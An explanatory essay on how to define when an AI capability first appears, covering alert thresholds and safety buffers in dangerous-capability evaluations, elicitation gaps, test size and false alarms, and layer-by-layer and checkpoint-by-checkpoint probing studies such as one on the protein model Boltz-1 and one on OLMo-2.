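# When does an AI capability begin? Definitions of onset and early-warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities

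## What counts as the first appearance of a capability

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model could add to the risk of severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or carrying out AI research without people. Most large AI developers run them as part of a safety framework, a published policy for managing such risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of these developers, describes how the tests fit into a framework. In the framework, the developer names abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. The tests then show whether a new model has any of them, and the developer uses the results when deciding on safeguards, release and further training.

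A capability threshold is a named level of ability. Developers could instead set a limit on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do, or on estimated risk, which nobody can yet calculate reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the compromise most frameworks have chosen. It also gives a reason to set them early, since protection against weapons and advanced cyberattacks may take a lot of money and time to build. The brief leaves open the question of how to tell that a model has crossed a threshold. This is even harder for outsiders to judge because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out, company thresholds differ and often rest on private tests.

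A warning has to come before a model crosses a capability threshold, so it needs a lower threshold of its own, called an alert threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led AI project, proposes a "significant buffer" between the abilities that staff must report and those that would stop development or deployment. This seems clearly right, but it leaves open how large the buffer should be and what scale to measure it on.

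Test scores often rise gradually from chance level to near-perfect over a long stretch of training or across many models, so someone has to choose where the capability begins. The onset is the first point along some axis (a layer of the network, a training step, a model size, or a date) at which a capability or signal counts as present under a stated rule. Different rules can put the onset at very different points on the same curve.

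### Probes, checkpoints, floors and elicitation

Some onsets are locations inside the network. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on a layer's activations to test whether some piece of information can be read from them, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe works from layer 12 onwards and fails before it, layer 12 is the onset by depth. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

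A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Testing successive checkpoints shows when in the training run an ability appeared, to within the interval between two checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) applies this method to Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints. It places the onset midway between the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next word is correct and the checkpoint before it. The same ability appeared at different times in runs that differed only in the network's random starting values, so an onset date from one run may not hold for another run of the same recipe.

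The floor is the score achievable without the capability. On a four-choice test, guessing gives 25%. For a probe, the floor may be the score the same classifier gets on an untrained network or from word counts alone, and it can be surprisingly high. When theory doesn't supply a floor, researchers can estimate one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which tracks small working parts of a network as they develop, uses a null distribution, the spread of scores expected when there is nothing to find. It sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of that spread. This percentile stayed stable throughout training, so one threshold worked for the whole run, whereas the highest null score fluctuated.

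Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. It includes better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing time per answer, and fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for advanced models, requires developers who sign it to elicit at least as well as the people who might misuse the model could. The difference between what a test shows and what the same model does after more effort is called the elicitation gap, and it can be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory error. With better scaffolding (the software around a model that supplies tools and structures its work), the same model exploited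 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

### Four onsets on one curve

An invented example shows how far apart the dates can lie. Suppose a developer trains a series of models, each with twice the computing power of the one before, and gives each the same four-choice test. Let x count the doublings from some starting point, and let the expected score be

s(x) = 0.25 + 0.65 / (1 + exp(−(x − 6)))

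The curve rises very slowly from its 25% floor, climbs fastest at x = 6, where the score is 57.5%, and levels off just under 90%. Computing power is a simplification here, because better algorithms also raise ability. Barnett and Thiergart note that some safety frameworks use "effective compute" to cover both. What follows holds for either measure.

The above-chance onset answers the question of when anyone can tell that the model does more than guess:

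above-chance onset = the smallest x with s(x) ≥ c + 1.645 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

Here c is the floor and n is the number of questions. A model that only guesses will average 25%, and the square root is the standard deviation of its scores. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the floor gives a mark that a pure guesser passes only 5% of the time, assuming its scores are normally distributed (a one-sided 5% test). With 200 questions, the standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points and the mark is 30.0%. The curve reaches it at x = 3.5.

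At that point the model still gets about seven questions in ten wrong, which is hardly what most people mean by having an ability. A fixed-threshold onset is closer to ordinary usage. It answers the question of when the model is good enough for some purpose, with a mark θ that the tester chooses in advance:

fixed-threshold onset = the smallest x with s(x) ≥ θ

For θ = 60%, the curve gives x = 6.15. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* to date skills across training checkpoints. Some researchers add a condition so that one lucky score does not count. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), for example, requires a score of at least 50% at three consecutive checkpoints. It also tests thresholds between 30% and 70%. On hard tasks, an early sign inside the network preceded the ability at every threshold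 tested, but on easy tasks, whether it came first depended on the threshold.

The ceiling onset answers a different question again, that of when the ability has more or less stopped growing. With M as the highest value of the score, and 90% as the share of the total gain,

ceiling onset = the smallest x with s(x) ≥ c + 0.9 × (M − c)

On the invented curve, the mark is 83.5%, which the score reaches at x = 8.2. Liu and colleagues also try a similar rule that takes a share of the model's best score without subtracting the floor. Ninety per cent of the best score is 81%, which the curve reaches at x = 7.8. Both versions are awkward for early warning because M is known only once the climb is over. They also ignore the absolute level of the model's best score, so a weak model that peaks at 40% has its ceiling onset at 38.5%. This may partly explain why, in the experiments by Liu and colleagues,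 different models acquired skills in a consistent order under fixed marks but not under relative ones.

The ceiling onset comes 4.7 doublings of computing power after the above-chance onset, a factor of about 26. Two developers looking at the same curve could therefore report that the ability appears at scales that differ by that factor, and both would be right.

The last definition changes the curve and can keep any of the marks above. It answers the question of when somebody could get the ability out of the model:

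elicited onset = the smallest x at which the best score by any method in the set E is ≥ θ

The definition has to include the set E, because other people can't apply a standard like "we tried hard". Suppose good elicitation raises a model's score as much as two doublings of computing power would. The whole curve then shifts two units to the left, so the elicited model passes 60% at x = 4.15 and rises detectably above chance at x = 1.5.

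The elicitation gap is, by assumption, two doublings at every x, but in percentage points it grows from about 7 at x = 2.15 to 26 at x = 4.15 and 30 at x = 5. A developer who measures a gap of a few percentage points on a weak model and allows for the same gap on its successors will therefore leave far too small a margin.

### How the number of questions moves the date

The above-chance onset has a peculiarity that the fixed and ceiling marks do not share. Its position depends on the size of the test.

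| Questions | Score needed | Above-chance onset (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.1% | 4.3 |
| 200 | 30.0% | 3.5 |
| 800 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 25.7% | 1.5 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the margin above chance needed to rule out luck, which on this curve moves the onset earlier by 0.7 to 0.8 of a doubling. The formula puts the expected score above 25% at every x, so a large enough test would detect the ability in a model of any size. The date at which models are "first better than chance" therefore depends as much on the test as on the model, and a report that gives such a date without the number of questions leaves its definition of onset incomplete.

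At the onset, the expected score equals the mark, so a test would miss the capability about half the time. Repeated testing also raises the risk of false positives. If a developer tests 20 models that all guess, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 5% mark by luck. Requiring three passes in a row, as with the checkpoints above, solves this problem when measurements are cheap and close together, but not for a developer who tests only at long intervals and cannot wait for two more results.

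### When the alarm has to sound

This example assumes that 60% on this test is the dangerous level. According to the Frontier Model Forum report, one of the most challenging parts of an assessment is deciding what score represents a real lowering of the barriers to harm. Assessors often use human expert performance as the reference point for lack of a better one.

People who might misuse a model will not limit themselves to the developer's default prompts, so the onset that matters is the elicited one, x = 4.15. Suppose also that tests are two doublings apart. A model tested at x = 2.15 will then have successors up to x = 4.15 before the next test. The alarm must therefore go off at every test from x = 2.15 onwards, because if it does not go off at 2.15, the next result will arrive when the danger is already present.

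At x = 2.15, the model scores 26.4% without elicitation. This is effectively chance, and the model would pass the 30% threshold on a 200-question test only 12% of the time. With elicitation, the same model scores 33.9%. A 200-question test detects this 87% of the time, but a 50-question test has a threshold of 35.1% and detects it only 43% of the time.

A miss occurs when the alarm stays silent at a test and the dangerous level arrives before the next test. A false alarm occurs when the alarm sounds but the dangerous level does not arrive before the next test. The 5% in the one-sided test is the false-alarm rate for a model that only guesses, and the elicited tests above have miss rates of 13% and 57%. Lead time is how far ahead of the dangerous level the alarm sounds. In the example, an alarm at 2.15 gives two doublings of lead time, and an alarm at 4.15 gives none.

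The general rule for the safety buffer, the distance between the alert threshold and the capability threshold, follows from the same steps. Start from the point at which the test as actually run would show the dangerous score, and move back by

safety buffer = progress between tests + elicitation gap + measurement error

with all three terms in the units of the axis. The alert mark has to be one that the expected score reaches by then. The last term is the extra climb that turns a coin toss into reliable detection. With 200 questions, the curve needs 0.84 doublings to go from the point where half of tests sound the alarm to the point where 95% do.

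For the unelicited test, the buffer is 2 + 2 + 0.84 = 4.84 doublings, so the latest acceptable alert onset is x = 6.15 − 4.84 = 1.31. The test first rises detectably above chance at 3.5, more than two doublings too late. The elicited test's score already includes the elicitation effort, so that term drops out of the buffer and the latest acceptable onset is 4.15 − 2.84, again 1.31. This test first rises detectably above chance at 1.52, only 0.21 doublings too late, which is why the detection rate at 2.15 was 87% and not 95%.

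More questions can close this gap. Holding both misses and false alarms to 5% at x = 2.15 takes about 280 questions with elicitation and about 11,000 without it. Because elicitation reduces the number of questions needed about fortyfold, it is probably the more practical way to get warning where expert-written questions are scarce. The developer could also keep the 200 questions and lower the alert mark to 28.4%, which catches 95% of the dangerous cases but raises the false-alarm rate for a guessing model to about 14%.

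Whether to risk more false alarms or more missed capabilities depends on the consequences of each. The Frontier Model Forum report says that developers may deliberately send too many models on to further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than some additional testing. It also says that a closer look at a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and that full simulations of a threat are too expensive to run on every model. Still, wasting a few weeks seems better than missing a harmful capability, at least as long as false alarms are rare enough for people to keep taking them seriously.

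In the European Commission text, the European code's safety margin has to account for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. These are much the same factors as in the invented example, but the code also includes the chance that safeguards fail or that somebody gets around them. The code gives no numbers. Signatories choose a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" and have to justify it.

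The elicitation gap is the only term in the rule that nobody can measure fully. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better method, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations give only lower bounds on ability. Methods also keep improving after a model's release, so the Frontier Model Forum report suggests leaving room for better techniques or giving results an expiry date. If someone in the example later finds a method that adds one more doubling, the danger comes at 3.15 and the alarm is due at 1.15, where the developer's elicited test gives 28.6%. With 200 questions, the test would fail to raise the alarm about two times in three.

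The rule ensures only that the alarm comes before the danger, and it may come only just before. If tests fall at x = 2.14 and 4.14, and only the later one triggers the alarm, the lead time is a hundredth of a doubling. A developer whose safeguards take a year to build has to add that year to the buffer, along with the time the evaluation takes. The European Commission text describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for an evaluation in most cases. The lead time needed also depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse by outsiders with few resources, a developer who discovers the ability late can still withhold the model. But a model that might act dangerously by itself, or that a capable state might steal, is a risk during training and internal use, before any release decision.

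These figures assume a gentle slope. If the invented curve is four times as steep, with exp(−4(x − 6)) in the formula, the elicited model still becomes dangerous at about the same point, x = 4.04. But the alarm must now go off by x = 2.04, where the expected score is 25.03%, and reliable detection would take more than 30 million questions. Testing four times as often, every half doubling, moves the deadline to x = 3.54 and raises the expected score there to 34%. The buffer therefore cannot be longer than the stretch of the curve over which the rise is detectable, and a developer can learn the length of that stretch only from earlier measurements of similar curves.

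The other option is to test for a precursor capability, an easier one that should appear earlier. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can safely rely on this. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the interval between tests, a problem that more frequent testing could fix. But a common cause, such as a new training method, may also produce both capabilities at once. The first model to test positive for the precursor would then already be dangerous, however often the developer ran the test.

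## Layers: where a signal becomes readable inside a network

A precursor could be an easier task, or a signal inside the network that a probe can read before anything shows in the model's behaviour. Researchers usually report the layer at which such a signal first appears. A layer number is not a date, so it gives no lead time by itself. But anyone with a finished network can measure all its layers repeatedly, with real and scrambled labels, to find out how often a rule for onset goes wrong. This is much harder to do with a series of expensive models.

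Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, ran this check on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the structure of proteins together with the small molecules that bind to them. Boltz-1 refines its internal description of a protein in 48 successive layers, called blocks. After each block, the team trained a separate probe to identify the amino acids that line a binding pocket, the site where a drug or other small molecule attaches. About one amino acid in 15 lines a pocket. The team used 1,820 proteins released after the model's training data ended, and kept 534 of them for testing. They wanted to know whether pocket information becomes readable at a later block when the protein is unfamiliar.

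### Runs of lucky layers

The previous section's condition of three consecutive checkpoints is a persistence rule, which identifies an onset only where the score stays above a threshold for several measurements in a row. This helps exclude noise, which often pushes a score above the threshold but seldom keeps it there.

How rarely chance produces such a run depends on how similar the neighbouring measurements are. In Boltz-1, as in language models, each block adds an update to the numbers it receives and passes on the sum. Most of a probe's input after block 13 was already there after block 12, so a chance pattern that helped the probe at one block will probably help it at the next. Three good layers in a row may therefore all result from the same chance pattern.

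Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled the labels within each protein to find out what scores chance alone could produce. Each protein kept its number of amino acids labeled as pocket, but the labels were now assigned at random. They then retrained and rescored the probe at each of the 48 blocks, using the same 100 shuffles at every block. The 48 scores from each shuffle therefore form a curve over depth, with the same kind of chance runs that a real curve has. A new shuffle at every block would have broken up those runs and made long ones look rarer than they are.

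The threshold at each block is the 96th of the 100 shuffled scores in ascending order, which luck alone beats just under 5% of the time. The persistence rule is then

onset layer = the smallest ℓ with M(ℓ + j) > τ(ℓ + j) for j = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4

where M is the probe's score and τ the threshold at that layer. To measure the false-alarm rate, the authors took each shuffled curve in turn, set the thresholds from the other 99, and checked whether the rule reported an onset. The table compares their results with what simple probability gives for 48 unrelated layers that each have a 5% chance of passing.

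| Layers required in a row | False alarms if layers were unrelated | False alarms on shuffled Boltz-1 data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 68–71% |
| 2 | 11% | 22–32% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 12–17% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 5–9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4–7% |
| 7 | under 0.001% | 2–4% |

Correlation between layers makes false alarms rarer under the single-layer rule, because 48 similar scores give fewer separate chances for an error than 48 unrelated ones, but it makes them more common under the rule that requires a run of layers. If the layers were unrelated, three in a row would pass by chance on about one curve in 180, but this happened on about one in seven. Checking each layer separately would never reveal the problem, since each has the intended 5% error rate.

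The ranges cover four groups of proteins with 100 shuffled curves each, so the spread between 4% and 7% could easily be chance. The difference between three layers and five is too large and consistent to be chance.

The five-layer rule was chosen before any work on the real model, using artificial data with a known answer. In this test, 200 made-up proteins passed through 65 stages, with a signal injected at a chosen stage. In the correlated version, the noise at each stage was 0.9 times the previous stage's noise plus new noise, giving a correlation of 0.81 between stages two apart and 0.66 between stages four apart. With a weak signal injected at stage 20, the three-layer rule reported an onset at stage 1, while the five-layer rule reported stage 20. When the noise at different stages was unrelated, the three-layer rule was only two stages late. Strong signals were detected at exactly the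 right stage in every version.

This is good evidence against the three-layer rule but weaker evidence for the five-layer rule. The weak signal's scores ran from 0.122 to 0.164 and the threshold was 0.132, so small changes in the scores could greatly shift where they cross it. Resampling the proteins gave onsets anywhere from stage 0 to stage 22 under the five-layer rule, and the paper itself says that an interval this wide leaves an onset effectively unresolved. The false-alarm rates on real activations are the better reason to trust the five-layer rule.

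Whether five is the right run length also depends on the data. In *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020) tested persistence rules on simulated brain recordings with ten readings per second and noise smoothed over about half a second. A run of three readings reduced false alarms, but only a run of five, which spans the half second, brought them down to the intended rate. By the same logic, a recording with 20 readings per second would need a run of ten. Researchers who probe a different network, or measure only every fourth layer, have to calibrate their own run length.

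This also qualifies the previous section's remedy for lucky scores. Three passes in a row are easiest to get when checkpoints are close together, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their weights, so a lucky pass at one can repeat at the next. Giving them all the same questions adds to this risk.

### The same first block for every protein

After setting the rule, the researchers sorted the test proteins by whether the model could have seen related proteins in training and whether it could have seen similar pockets. The probe scores higher when it ranks pocket amino acids above the rest, and a random ranking would score about 0.07.

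| Protein family | Pocket | Above-chance onset (block) | 90% of gain (block) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Familiar | 0 | 14 | 0.609 |
| Familiar | Familiar | 0 | 15 | 0.540 |
| New | New | 0 | 17 | 0.476 |
| Familiar | New | 0 | 22 | 0.270 |

Blocks are numbered from 0. The probe beat its threshold at all 48 blocks in all four groups, so onset was at block 0 in every group and the planned comparison of onsets showed no difference. After the first block, the probe already did two to four times as well as a random ranking, while the thresholds were only about a fifth to a quarter above the random level. Any run length would have given the same result, so the careful calibration made no difference here.

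If a signal is already readable at the first measured point, that point is only an upper bound on its onset. Boltz-1 processes an alignment of related protein sequences before its first block, and no measurements were taken at that stage. Pocket information may have become readable there, or it may have been present in the input from the start.

For this case they had a second measure, the block at which the score has made 90% of its gain. This is a ceiling onset, except that the gain is measured from the first block's score instead of from guessing. The measure separates the groups, but only the last place in the order is stable. New pockets in familiar families came last with all three sets of internal features probed, at blocks 22, 27 and 26, while the other groups changed places. The paper gives no error margins for these depths. The late group also has the lowest peak, and when the gain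 is small, noise in the highest score can shift the 90% mark a long way. So the delay is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Strength mistaken for timing

Suppose that two signals both start at layer 10 and rise in a straight line for 20 layers. The strong one gains four points per layer and the weak one gains one, and the threshold is eight points above the floor. The strong signal crosses at layer 12 and the weak one at layer 18. In general, the crossing comes at

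crossing layer = starting layer + (threshold − floor) / gain per layer

so a weaker signal looks later even when both start together. In this example, a share-of-gain rule does not have the problem, since both signals reach 90% of their own gain at layer 28.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues anticipated this problem. They expected wholly unfamiliar proteins to give a signal that was both weaker and later, so mistaking a weaker signal for a later one would have favoured their hypothesis. They therefore planned to compare pairs of artificial datasets that differed only in signal strength, to measure how much delay strength alone could cause, and to claim a difference in timing only if the real delay was larger. They did not subtract the artificial delay from the real one, because its size depends on details of the simulation. The same confusion can arise when comparing two AI models. If one passes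 a fixed threshold a year after the other, it may have started later or improved more slowly, and we can't tell which from the two dates alone.

Even a single signal can be detected late. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, simulated brain recordings in which an effect began at 160 milliseconds and grew gradually. Six common methods typically placed the onset 22 to 44 milliseconds too late because the early rise was too faint to detect. More trials reduced the delay for most methods. The method with the smallest typical delay also placed the onset too early in 32% of runs. Change-point detection, which looks for where a curve's average and spread shift, looks like the better tool because it was typically 24 milliseconds late but early in only 6% of runs. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues knew of this work but kept their threshold rule because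 they had committed to it in advance.

Rousselet left out methods that define onset as a share of the peak because, by definition, they give late onsets. That objection is fair when the aim is to find when an effect becomes detectable, but weaker when the aim is to find when most of the growth is over, which is how the Boltz-1 study uses its 90% mark.

### Why not report the peak layer

Many probing studies report the layer with the highest score instead of an onset. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues give two reasons against this. The highest of 48 noisy scores is partly high by luck, so it overstates how readable the information is. The peak also marks the layer where the information is easiest to read, and the information can be reliably available long before that layer.

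The layer where a probe scores highest can be close to meaningless. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes for false statements in a Llama model peaked at block 14 on one set of natural questions and at block 28 on an artificial set. But the artificial set was so easy that the probes scored a perfect 1.000 at several late blocks, so the choice among those blocks was arbitrary. The gap between the two peaks therefore doesn't show that the model handles artificial questions later.

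Researchers who need to pick a best layer can at least avoid inflating its score through a lucky choice. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, selects the layer using only the training data and then scores it on held-out examples. This does not make the choice of layer any more stable.

### What the prompt already gives away

In the protein study, the floor comes from shuffled labels. For language models, this floor is often too low, because the wording of a question alone can predict what the probe is trained to detect.

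*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) examines where such a signal becomes readable in five Qwen2.5 models. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They then trained probes to predict high or low disagreement from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random high-disagreement question above a random low-disagreement one, so guessing gives 0.5. They defined onset as the first of 21 depths at which the AUROC was at least 0.65 and remained so at the next depth.

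On factual questions the average onset came 7% of the way through the network, and on mathematics problems 28%. But at the onset layer, the probe did not outperform a classifier trained only on weighted word counts from the prompt in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. The difference in onset is therefore weak evidence that a model registers early whether it can recall a fact and needs more layers to assess a calculation.

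Their results also show why the onsets came so early. In 17 of the 24 combinations the onset lay within the first 15% of the network, and in 16 of those 17 the word counts alone scored above the fixed mark of 0.65. They did so in only two of the seven combinations with later onsets. Where word counts alone were enough to pass the mark, the probe could pass it as soon as the first few layers had carried some information about the words to the end of the prompt. The clearest late onsets are on grade-school arithmetic problems, where word counts predict little and the probe passes the mark 30% to 60% of the way through the network.

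The probes still have some value. A combination entered the comparison only if its probe beat the word counts at some depth, so the deeper layers seem to hold information beyond the word counts. An onset measured from the higher word-count baseline would be more informative, and for factual questions it would usually come later.

The spacing of the measurements also affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues first planned to measure at five depths, spaced 25% of the network apart, and every onset fell at 25%, 50% or 75%. With this spacing, the gap between the onsets for factual and mathematical questions was 14 percentage points, with borderline statistical support. With 21 depths, the gap grew to 21 points and the support became much stronger, but the researchers designed this finer test after seeing the first result.

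A classifier that sees only the text can do nearly as well as a probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) beat a classifier trained on word counts from the responses by only 0.01 to 0.08 on the same kind of scale. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only as far as it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier trained on the prompt. This seems right to me as a minimum standard.

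 Word counts are still a weak stand-in for what a prompt gives away, since they ignore word order and meaning.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used a stronger baseline. Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, answered 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question. A probe on its activations predicted which requests these were with up to 87% accuracy. The same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, reached 72%, presumably because some requests are plainly more ambiguous than others. The large model's probe beat shuffled labels from layer 4 onwards, had passed the small model's 72% by layer 20, and levelled off from layer 36. Any of these three layers could count as the onset, depending on which explanation the researcher wants to rule out.

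Shuffled labels rule out chance as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, and a prompt baseline rules out clues in the wording. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends a comparison with a copy of the network that has random weights. If a probe does equally well on that copy, the network's training contributed nothing to the signal the probe detects.

### Present only when nearly perfect

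In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) applies the opposite extreme from a low fixed mark to the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, counting information as present at a layer only when a probe's accuracy is at or near 100%. One set of probes had to pick the total of an addition problem from ten candidates, such as 500 to 509. Their accuracy stayed near chance up to layer 8, rose slowly, climbed steeply around layer 16 and settled near 100% from layer 19. An above-chance rule would put the onset at about layer 8, a third of the network earlier.

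The choice of rule also changes the order in which signals count as readable. Probes for carrying a digit began to improve around layer 14 and came close to 100% by layer 19. By Yan's standard, carries and totals become readable at about the same depth, but by an above-chance standard, totals become readable about six layers before carries. The order matters for Yan's larger question of whether the model adds in steps, as people do.

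The strict standard is reasonable because a probe that is right 40% of the time may be detecting only something related to the total, such as its rough size or whether it is even. A near-perfect probe is less likely to be doing this. But whether a probe becomes near-perfect also depends on its training. Totals from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe can tell them apart by that digit alone. Yet a separate probe for the last digit of any three-digit total levelled off only after layer 28. Yan interprets the later depth as a distinct stage of processing. However, the digit probes had 1,000 examples in all, while the probes for totals had 400 for each candidate and a narrower range of problems, so differences between the probes may explain some of the nine-layer gap.

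### Readable information and used information

Yan acknowledges that even near-perfect probes do not prove that the model uses what they find. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

Jalal-Kamali did this for the clarifying questions. In the layer 40 activations, adding the direction that separates the two kinds of request raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. Removing the direction from all layers cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the readable information does drive behaviour in this case.

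A signal that can be read inside a network does not always affect the output, or may not do so at the layer where it is easiest to read. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play both sides of 28 conversations between research partners, who ranged from high-school student to professor. A probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing and 32% for surface features of the text. They then replaced one partner's activation pattern with another's and measured how much of the difference reached the last layer. Only 1% did when they made the swap at layer 8, compared with 86% at layer 36. At layer 40 more than 90% did, but the probe's accuracy there had fallen to near chance.

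The early figure is more informative than the late one, because a change made close to the point of measurement has little chance to fade. Later layers may process the partner's words again and override an early change. The study covers one model and a small set of conversations, so the exact layers may not generalize.

Much smaller networks allow a cleaner test. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but deleting that information from the activations had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when a random attention link was blocked. Sharma and colleagues add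 that the nesting information probably helps direct attention, so the small effect of deleting it does not prove that the model doesn't use it.

A network can also use information that probes can barely read. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, the parts of the middle layers that represent the objects affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count easily from the same parts, but those parts no longer affected the answer. The layer where a probe first succeeds can therefore come before or after the layer where the network starts to use the information. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports both readability and use. It dates each intermediate step of a small model's computation by the first depth at which a probe beats its shuffled-label version by 50 percentage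 points, then swaps in activations from another prompt to check that the model relies on that step.

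## Training checkpoints: several dates for one property

Running the same probe on successive checkpoints shows when a signal becomes readable, as well as where. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with 16 layers. It used 37 checkpoints, taken every 1,000 training steps from step 0 (untrained) to step 36,000. By then the model had trained on about 76 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 3.5% of its full training.

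The probes had to separate the two halves of sentence pairs, using a layer's activations averaged over the whole sentence. There were four sets of pairs:

- **Moral words:** 240 pairs swap a morally loaded word for a neutral one, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".
- **Sentiment:** 210 pairs swap praise for criticism, such as "excellent food" for "terrible food".
- **Moral meaning in context:** 200 pairs keep the same action and change a milder word. In one, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him.
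- **Syntax:** 210 pairs set a correct sentence against a faulty one, as in "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report".

The study uses a fixed-threshold onset:

onset step = the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, is at least 0.70

The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees only weighted word counts.

| Sentence pairs | Word counts alone | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at onset | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
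|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 |
| Moral meaning in context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 |

The order of the last two is uncertain. The average of four runs crosses the mark at step 5,000, but the individual runs, which split the pairs differently between training and testing, crossed at 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Two of the four therefore came after syntax, which has only one run. Each run tested the probe on 40 pairs, so an accuracy of 70% at one layer has a standard error of about five percentage points, and averaging over layers helps little because neighbouring layers are so alike. The curve also never rises more than a few points above the mark, so a small error in the score can move the date by thousands of steps.

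Reblitz-Richardson also split the moral words into six kinds of concern, such as harm, fairness and authority. Accuracy first reached 100% for authority at step 1,000, for harm and fairness at step 2,000, and for the other three at step 3,000. But each test had only 16 sentences, and at step 1,000 authority was ahead of harm by just two correct answers. Reblitz-Richardson rightly does not treat this as the order in which the model learned them.

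### An order that follows the word counts

The four onsets come in the same order as the word-count scores. With four sets, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24, but there is also an obvious mechanism. Averaging activations over a sentence preserves a lot of information about which words it contains, so a probe can separate "betrayed" from "greeted" as soon as the network gives the two words different enough activations. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and interprets the onset at step 1,000 as the date when moral vocabulary becomes separable, not when the model represents moral meaning.

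In the table, the probe for moral words scores ten percentage points below word counts at its onset, and the sentiment probe scores one point below. The comparison is rough because the probe scores average over strong and weak layers, but neither date marks the appearance of anything that a word count could not supply. If onset meant beating word counts, the date for moral words would be later, between step 1,000 and step 4,000, when the probe reached 0.942.

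An untrained network gives another floor. It averaged 0.586 on the moral words, presumably because even random weights turn different words into different activations. The paper uses a threshold of 0.70 to date the onset step but only 0.60 to find the onset layer. The untrained average is 0.014 below the lower threshold, and the paper's noise measurements imply that some early layers were above it before training began, so a network that has learned nothing can have an onset layer for moral words.

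*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes the untrained score in its rule. The study probed Pythia models for 35 categories of words, such as animal names, in the weights that convert final activations into scores for possible next words. A category counts as readable once probe accuracy is at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its untrained value, for three checkpoints in a row. The study also compared probe accuracy with results for shuffled labels and for random sets of similar words. By step 1,000, all 35 categories in the smallest model had met the rule and exceeded both comparisons.

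On OLMo's moral words, this rule would set the mark at 0.636 and leave the onset at step 1,000. Subtracting the untrained score removes what random weights provide, but not what the model gains just by learning to tell words apart. Removing that gain requires a floor based on the word counts.

The sets also differ in their final scores. Measured from the 0.50 expected from guessing, a score of 0.70 is about 43% of the way to the final score for moral words and 42% for sentiment, but 74% for moral meaning in context and 73% for syntax. The last two therefore count as having begun only after nearly three-quarters of their total gain. This confuses strength with timing, a problem that also affects comparisons between layers.

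### Five dates for moral meaning in context

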